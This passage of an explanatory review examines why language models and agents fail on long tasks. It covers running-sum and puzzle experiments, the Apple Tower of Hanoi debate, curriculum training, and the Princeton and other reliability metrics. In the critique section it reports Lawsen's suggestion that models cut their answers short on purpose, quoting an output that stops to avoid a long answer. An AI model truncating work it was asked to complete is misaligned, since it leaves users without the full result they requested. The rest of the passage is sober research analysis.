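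An agent's mistakes can also change things outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning using planted histories with no environment attached. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the record of the deletion does not bring the file back, and the agent no longer knows what it did. Clearing the history can also remove useful information. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small agents tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and that the wording of the failed call causes the repetition, not the error message. A developer who deletes both therefore also loses the explanation of why the call failed.

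Asking models to check themselves gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new word, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better in early turns, but the extra checking filled their context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. This kind of check is itself a long calculation, with the same weaknesses as the original one.

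Giving the model the correct state from outside worked far better. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. When each message also included the last correct count, it failed in none. Neutral text of the same length did not help. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or warehouse stock. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy over the whole run by 52 to 59 percentage points. The summary also shortened the text and removed old mistakes, as well as supplying the right numbers, so the gain does not isolate the effect of self-conditioning. In both experiments, the state came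 from a program that already had the right answer, which is possible for a budget or a stock list but not for many other tasks.

### How many steps fit in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once to find the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, managed more than 100. Size cannot explain that difference, but the comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning and longer thinking each contributed, because R1 introduced both together.

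Larger models still completed more turns than smaller ones when the models could reason. With ten words per turn, this was true of both Qwen3 thinking models and Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning.

The best-known results are for four commercial thinking models from 2025, all of which their developers have since replaced:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
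|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The error rates come from applying the constant-error formula to the measured lengths, and they cover only errors the model failed to fix while thinking. Sinha and colleagues could afford only 20 to 50 runs for each commercial model. With so few runs, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction, so the gap between Claude and Grok is weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-5's lead is too large to attribute to this uncertainty, but the experiment doesn't explain it.

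Addition can in theory be done in parallel, so a future model might learn to add a list without working through it in order. Its score would then no longer measure how well it handles a long sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, a problem that theorists believe a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve for arbitrarily long chains. The results followed the same pattern as for addition. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and all did substantially better with it. In the turn-by-turn version, a model cannot add the whole list in parallel, because it receives each word only after answering the one before.

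### From running sums to real agents

The running sum's simplicity makes it a clean experiment but limits what it can show about ordinary work. A real agent chooses among many actions, often has several good ways to proceed, and can sometimes undo a mistake. Task accuracy doesn't reflect such corrections, because a run that goes wrong on turn 5 counts as a failure even if it returns to the correct total on turn 6. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

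The researchers also looked for self-conditioning outside their own task by reading failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

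Repeated mistakes are common among the failures in these figures, but this is weak evidence that earlier mistakes caused later ones. The researchers judged the cases by hand, looked only at runs that failed, and could not rerun an agent with its first error removed. An agent may also repeat itself because it has not found a better approach.

Errors do not always accumulate. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of invented facts in long conversations, found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. But on its programming tasks, the rate of invented content fell as the conversation went on.

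## Experiments that deepen the reasoning

In the running-sum experiment, the prompt supplied every step and the model only had to carry them out. Most hard problems also require the solver to find the steps, or to work out how one result feeds into the next. Researchers have built tests that vary how much of this extra work a problem requires. The best known came from Apple in 2025 and started an argument about whether thinking models can reason at all.

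### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that a researcher can enlarge without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
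| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

A program checked every move. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

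On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, although the thinking models reached that point at larger sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their token budget was unused. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that longer thinking has a limit. At the least, a larger token budget does not help a model that already leaves most of its budget unused.

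They then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. If the difficulty had been finding the method, supplying it should have helped. This supports Sinha and colleagues' view that models failed these long puzzles mainly in executing the steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs. Small slips adding up over a long solution can't easily explain a failure that early. River Crossing requires the solver to search for crossings that keep everyone safe, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Another reason, Shojaee and colleagues suggest, is that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which are probably rare on the web.

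Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move had the same chance of error, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both.

### What the critics got right

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles in their original experiment and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed the puzzles from a revised version, but this did not affect the collapse at three pairs, where a solution exists.

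Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete answer for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. The revised paper drops everything above 12 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models had collapsed before nine disks, and suggests that they cut their answers short on purpose, quoting one output that breaks off with a remark about not making the answer too long. That may explain some failures, but not wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves into a solution that needs 255.

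Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. The models evidently knew the method, but this program is a textbook exercise, so the result is little evidence of whether they could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that if models could use code, the test would not show how well they carry out logical steps themselves. For anyone who just needs the puzzle solved, though, the program is the better answer, because a computer will execute all 32,767 moves without error.

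Other critics blamed the randomness with which models choose each token, since a long answer gives it many chances to cause an error. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the likeliest token. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. So random choice was not the cause, but compounding errors could still be, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

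The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that thinking models from early 2025 failed abruptly on these puzzles, even with tokens left to use. It did not show that this limit was permanent, and a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and votes on each one has since solved a version requiring more than a million moves.

Such results can go out of date quickly, so a score near zero on a new kind of puzzle is poor evidence of a lasting barrier. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that take many actions to solve. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are not the Apple puzzles, so the scores don't show how current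 models would do on River Crossing.

The same list shows that a short test can reveal little about performance on a long one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle needs a single answer, only two points below Claude Fable 5.2. But Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The models differ in much more than size and the benchmarks in more than length, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

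### Problems whose steps depend on one another

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has more varied problems than the Apple puzzles, which repeat a few kinds of move. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but reaching the answer takes a network of interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are only a baseline.

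The designers chose steps that leading models could handle individually, and they attribute the failures to long-horizon reasoning. But compounding errors alone could produce such low scores, without any special weakness in managing long reasoning. A model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time would get all 100 steps of a problem right only about 10% of the time.

Neither test isolates the effect of model size. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) does so with Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered questions about long documents with tables, charts and figures. They received the pages that contained the evidence, so they did not have to search for it. Single-hop questions need one piece of evidence, and multi-hop questions require combining several.

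| Model size | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 51.0% | 29.0% | 21.9 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 74.4% | 49.9% | 24.5 points |

Larger models were clearly better at both, but the gap between the two remained. Google's Gemma-3 models showed a similar gap. The paper concludes that size improves the use of evidence in general but does not remove the extra difficulty of combining it.

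The gap alone is weak support for that conclusion. If a multi-hop question amounted to two single-hop questions and a model had to get both right, multi-hop accuracy would be the square of single-hop accuracy, or 26% for the small model and 55% for the large one. The small model did slightly better than this and the large one slightly worse. This is a hint that combining evidence improves more slowly than reading it, but the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

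Size has even less effect on some visual tasks. A 2026 study tested models on thirteen tasks about 3D objects and scenes. In one, models saw two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and had to count the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, while the best of sixteen models did so 7.2% of the time. Larger models did better on some of the other tasks, but none was reliable at this one. Longer thinking barely helped either, raising the average for twelve openly available models from 0.7% to 1.0%.

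Training on the task itself made far more difference, raising one 27-billion-parameter model's score from 3.0% to 68.6% after 800 examples. Yet when asked which colours were most common, the model answered correctly only 35.0% of the time from the images, compared with 74.2% when given its own counts as text. It had learned to produce the counts but often failed to use them for a closely related question.

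Both sets of results come from vision-language models, and part of the difficulty is visual. When the same coloured blocks appeared as flat tiles, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% without extra training. The results therefore can't show how much size helps when a model reasons over text alone.

### Training on chains of short problems

If larger models still lose accuracy when they have to combine steps, developers could train them on longer problems. Long problems with checkable answers are expensive to write, so Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, made them by chaining together short problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty's wallet costs ten times that amount, and after her savings and gifts she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter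 James writes to two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year. The model receives a reward only if the last number is right. *R-Horizon* also uses chains of dependent problems, but to test thinking models.

Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues describe the shortfall with an extra factor:

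P(first j problems correct) = p × σⱼ × P(first j − 1 correct)

Here p is accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is how reliably the model handles the added demands of position j, such as keeping track of earlier results. For two problems, the figures imply a σ of 0.51. Some of the lost accuracy may come from harder arithmetic, because inserting one answer into the next problem can produce awkward numbers.

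The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a curriculum, starting with single problems and moving up to chains of five. They compared it with three other ways of spending the same amount of compute:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
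| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems improved single-problem accuracy by four points but barely improved accuracy on chains of five. The curriculum raised σ for two problems from 0.51 to 0.79. But the model still solved only 9.8% of five-problem chains, whereas its 86.0% accuracy per problem would have produced 47% if errors were independent.

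The order of training matters because a correctness-only reward gives no credit for a partly correct chain. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, only about one attempt in a thousand is rewarded, and the model learns nothing from nearly all the others. With a curriculum, the model has mostly mastered the earlier steps before a new one is added, so many more attempts produce a useful signal. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with chain length under direct training, but only in proportion to length under a curriculum. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages.

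They also tested whether training had taught the model anything new or had only made it find its existing solutions more often. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any it had trained on, the curriculum-trained model did much better than the original model when each had 128 attempts. A model trained only on single problems had no such advantage. Some of the gain carried over to harder mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

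This is good evidence that reward training can improve how well a model combines steps, and that adding more of the usual short problems may not. But most of it comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy on long chains was still very low.

### What extra depth costs

Lengthening a chain of word problems doesn't make the individual problems more complicated. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ScaleLogic that varies the depth of a proof separately from the kinds of rule it uses. The simplest version has only "if-then" rules, and richer ones add "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties, followed by four statements, only one of which the model can prove. The other three come with similar proofs in which one fact or rule is missing or reversed, so the model can't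 easily spot the right answer by its appearance.

They trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking turned off at the start, using a correctness-only reward. For each depth D, they counted the training steps T that it took to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The results closely followed a power law, T ∝ D^γ, where a larger γ means that depth becomes expensive faster:

| Rules in the problem | γ | Increase in training steps when depth doubles |
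|---|---|---|
| "If-then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" added | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" added as well | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" and "for all" added as well | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

In every version, a power law fitted the growth in training steps with depth better than an exponential curve did. Exponential growth would soon make deeper reasoning impractical, whereas under the power laws ten times the depth would take about 11 times as many steps with the simplest rules and about 400 times as many with the richest, if the pattern continues well beyond the depths tested. Deeper problems also need longer answers, so total computation probably rises faster than the number of training steps.

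A curriculum reduced the training needed here too. With "if-then" and "and" rules, doubling the depth took 2.5 times as many training steps under a curriculum, 3.2 times with an even mix of depths and 5.1 times with only the deepest problems. Unlike in the chained word problems, the even mix and the deepest-only training eventually worked. This may be because guessing among four statements earns a reward a quarter of the time, while guessing a final number almost never does.

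Wang and colleagues conclude that weak long-horizon reasoning is not fundamental to the architecture, and that better training could overcome it. Their results support this within the range they tested. With the richest rules, however, models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to chance at about three times their training depth, so deeper training raised the limit but did not remove it.

The choice of training rules also affected how well the models did on other tasks. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest rules, but levelled off at around 52% with the simplest. More reinforcement learning on shallow, repetitive problems would therefore be a poor test of what reinforcement learning can do.

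### Does the architecture set a ceiling?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Yiu proposes that the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier text, can carry forward only a limited amount of information. Further training on worked solutions of ideal length raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as support for the view that the architecture itself limits accuracy.

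That training taught models to imitate solutions rather than rewarding them for finding their own, so it doesn't contradict the ScaleLogic results. The range from 19 to 31 can't be a general limit on sequential work, since GPT-5 completed more than 2,000 steps of the running sum in one turn. On one of these tasks, models with tools reached 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone, so a program is the safer choice for developers who need exact bookkeeping, whether or not the ceiling is real.

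*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that making models write out the state in detail did not increase the depth they could reach. Within each type of task, the average step at which a model's reasoning first went wrong predicted its accuracy better than its parameter count did. This is partly built into the measure, because a model that goes wrong later will finish more problems. Even so, a developer choosing between models would learn more by measuring that step on a sample of the intended work than by comparing the models' sizes.

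## Repeated runs of the same task across released models

Controlled experiments help explain why models fail on long tasks, but a company choosing an agent also needs to know whether newer models are more dependable than older ones. The direct way to find out is to give many released models the same tasks several times. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised doubts about newer models' reliability in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, but it predates most of the models discussed below and is now mainly of historical interest.

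### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They worked as agents on 165 questions from GAIA, the test of tool use and web searching, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

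Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions (including typos and abbreviations), with data in a different format, and with simulated tool failures. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. These are the main measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over tasks |
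| Robustness | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | 1 minus the Brier score |

A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, has an outcome consistency of 1. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The consistency scores in that version are therefore too low.

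The researchers also measured whether an agent took similar actions and used similar resources each time. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

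Those two ranges are hard to compare. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and no agent scored below 0.84 on it, so that part had little room to rise. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. Reliability therefore rose with capability, but some parts of it rose much more than others.

Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Claude models. Part of this improvement may come from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is 70 points too confident if it gets 20% of tasks right, but only 10 points too confident if it gets 80% right. Overconfidence was still severe on τ-bench. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

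Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench gains started from a very low level. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat informative, but more accurate agents did not always have more informative confidence. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an AUROC of 0.57 for the most accurate agent, which got 79.2% of answers right, and 0.76 for an agent that got 25.7% right. One possible reason is that a strong agent's remaining mistakes are the ones that look most like correct answers. A company that wanted to pass doubtful cases to a person would get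 little help from the most accurate agent's confidence.

On GAIA, rewording the instructions still cut one agent's accuracy by about a third, though it left another's unchanged. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but the test was mild. The researchers set faults to occur on 20% of tool calls, but in their pseudocode the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so all three fail 10.5% of the time and only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a badly broken system.

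Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. If this is right, making models larger could reduce their consistency, which is one part of reliability.

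### Consistent success and consistent failure

The formula for outcome consistency offers another explanation, because it gives full marks to an agent that fails every task. Rabanser and colleagues describe the measure as separating randomness from capability, but it does so only in part. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy, that minimum is zero. At 16.7%, it is 0.44, however erratic the agent is. Very weak and very strong agents should therefore both tend to score well, and they do:

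| Average accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% to 71.1% | 10 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 74.6% to 80.0% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent, but the least accurate agent ranks fifth in consistency. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues note that some models are more consistent on hard questions than on easy ones, probably because they keep failing the hard ones.

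Two models can have similar outcome consistency but differ in how likely they are to repeat a success, which matters more to someone who depends on an agent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had an outcome consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench with 20.5% accuracy, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists a consistency of 0.80 and 60.3% accuracy for that model. These figures imply a pass^2 of about 12% for Claude 3 Haiku and 53% for GPT-5.2. So if Claude 3 Haiku solved a task once, it had roughly a 60% chance of solving it on another attempt, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-5.2.

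The other measures also depend on accuracy to different degrees. Robustness compares each agent with its own normal accuracy, which is a reasonable way to separate the two. Predictability still rewards accuracy directly. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.80, while one that is right half the time and correctly reports 50% confidence scores only 0.75. This dependence on accuracy favours the newer, more accurate models, so it cannot explain why reliability rose slowly.

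Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero where they could. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so they ran on their developers' defaults. Several of the strongest models may therefore have chosen tokens more randomly than small models such as Claude 3 Haiku, which may put the newer models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

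The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of model size. Newer releases usually differ from older ones in data and training as well as size, and the study groups models by type, such as "efficient" or "reasoning", without comparing parameter counts. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but they differ in both their training and how long they think. The study includes GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, which is closer to a controlled comparison, but one pair is too little evidence for a general rule.

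### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. A model that gets everything right is consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Developers therefore still need to know whether an agent is predictable or erratic, because they can keep a predictable one away from the tasks it always fails.

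This is a good reason to measure reliability now, but it does not show that scaling will fail to make agents reliable, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96. On a fixed set of tasks, enough capability would eventually remove most of the inconsistency. The problem could persist if people keep giving agents harder work, because average accuracy might then never get close to 100%.

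The paper is cautious about scaling. It says that better task performance may not be enough and that reliability may need separate attention. Its research agenda says the results suggest that scaling alone is insufficient, but calls for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model. Princeton University's website makes a stronger claim, that "scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem". It bases this on the finding that larger models are often less consistent, which is the finding most affected by the consistency formula. The evidence supports only the paper's more cautious claim.

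### Longer tasks and "meltdowns"

Most tasks in the Princeton study are fairly short. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) varied task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, a standard agent loop and one with added memory. This produced 23,392 runs.

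With the standard loop, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The type of work mattered as much as the length. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the software engineering score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the document processing score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls, so the time a person needs can be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. Giving the agent a notepad to write to and reread did not help any of the ten models on long tasks, and it made six worse.

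Khanal and colleagues report that capability and reliability rankings diverge. By capability they mean success on the shortest tasks, and by reliability they mean success on the longest, so their reliability ranking does not measure whether a model succeeds every time. These results for six of the models show how the order changes:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
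| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B performed almost equally well on short tasks, but Llama did far better on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on long ones, although its short-task lead was only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The same four models led at both lengths, and the two rankings of all ten models have a correlation of about 0.8. Short tasks are therefore a useful guide to performance on long ones, but not good enough for choosing between models with similar short-task scores.

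Khanal and colleagues claim that the best models are the most likely to "melt down", meaning that they stop making coherent progress. On the longest tasks, meltdowns occurred in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, 4% of Kimi K2.5's and none of GLM-4.5 Air's, so the pattern does not hold for all four leading models. The researchers attribute the meltdowns to stronger models trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

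But their detector may not be measuring meltdowns. It measures the entropy of the agent's tool calls, or how varied they are, over five steps, and reports a meltdown when entropy rises above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, reads a file and then writes up its findings could set it off while working well. The detector would miss an agent stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, because its entropy would be low. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek V3 used a wide mix of tools than that it melted down.

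On the study's measure of how much variance grows on longer tasks, the four leading models had the largest increases, by factors of 2.4 to 2.6. Khanal and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as instability. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is greatest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on tasks under half an hour to 83.2% on longer ones, and that alone would make the variance 2.4 times as large. Variance falls for weak models because they fail nearly all the long tasks.

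### Bias and variance

An agent's errors can be mostly the same mistake repeated or mostly different from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

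error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that switches between options has variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

Because it is a share, error-incoherence can rise while a model gets better. For pass-or-fail tasks, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the sums work out like this:

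| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

If a model's chance of success on every task rises from 50% to 80%, its bias and variance both fall, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.50 to 0.80. In the Princeton scores for τ-bench, for example, GPT-5.2 had slightly less variance than Claude 3 Haiku and was much more likely to repeat a success. But variance made up about 13% of GPT-5.2's observed error and only 8% of Claude 3 Haiku's, because GPT-5.2 had far less error in total.

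Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though they did not test every model on every task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers' clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could have caused this. To check, the researchers split repeated answers to the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same in both.

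This does not show that extra thinking makes models erratic, because a model may write more on an attempt when it has already become confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This experiment is more relevant to a developer deciding how much thinking to allow, because it changes the budget deliberately.

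The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error.

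The researchers found the same imbalance in small transformers that they trained to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. This experiment isolates the effect of size better than a comparison between commercial releases does, but the task is very different from ordinary agent work.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, and their evidence supports this for larger models on hard questions. But larger models also failed less often on those questions, and users mostly care about how often a model fails. The results suggest that the remaining failures will be hard to predict from one run to the next.

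Averaging can reduce inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each option. Averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. This works when a model can answer a question many times without risk. They point out that it is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo an action and try again.

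## How long a task models complete, on benchmarks and inside companies

METR's time horizons, which measure a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, are the best-known evidence that newer models can complete longer tasks. OpenAI and Google have since released figures on their own staff's work, and agents do much worse on that work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

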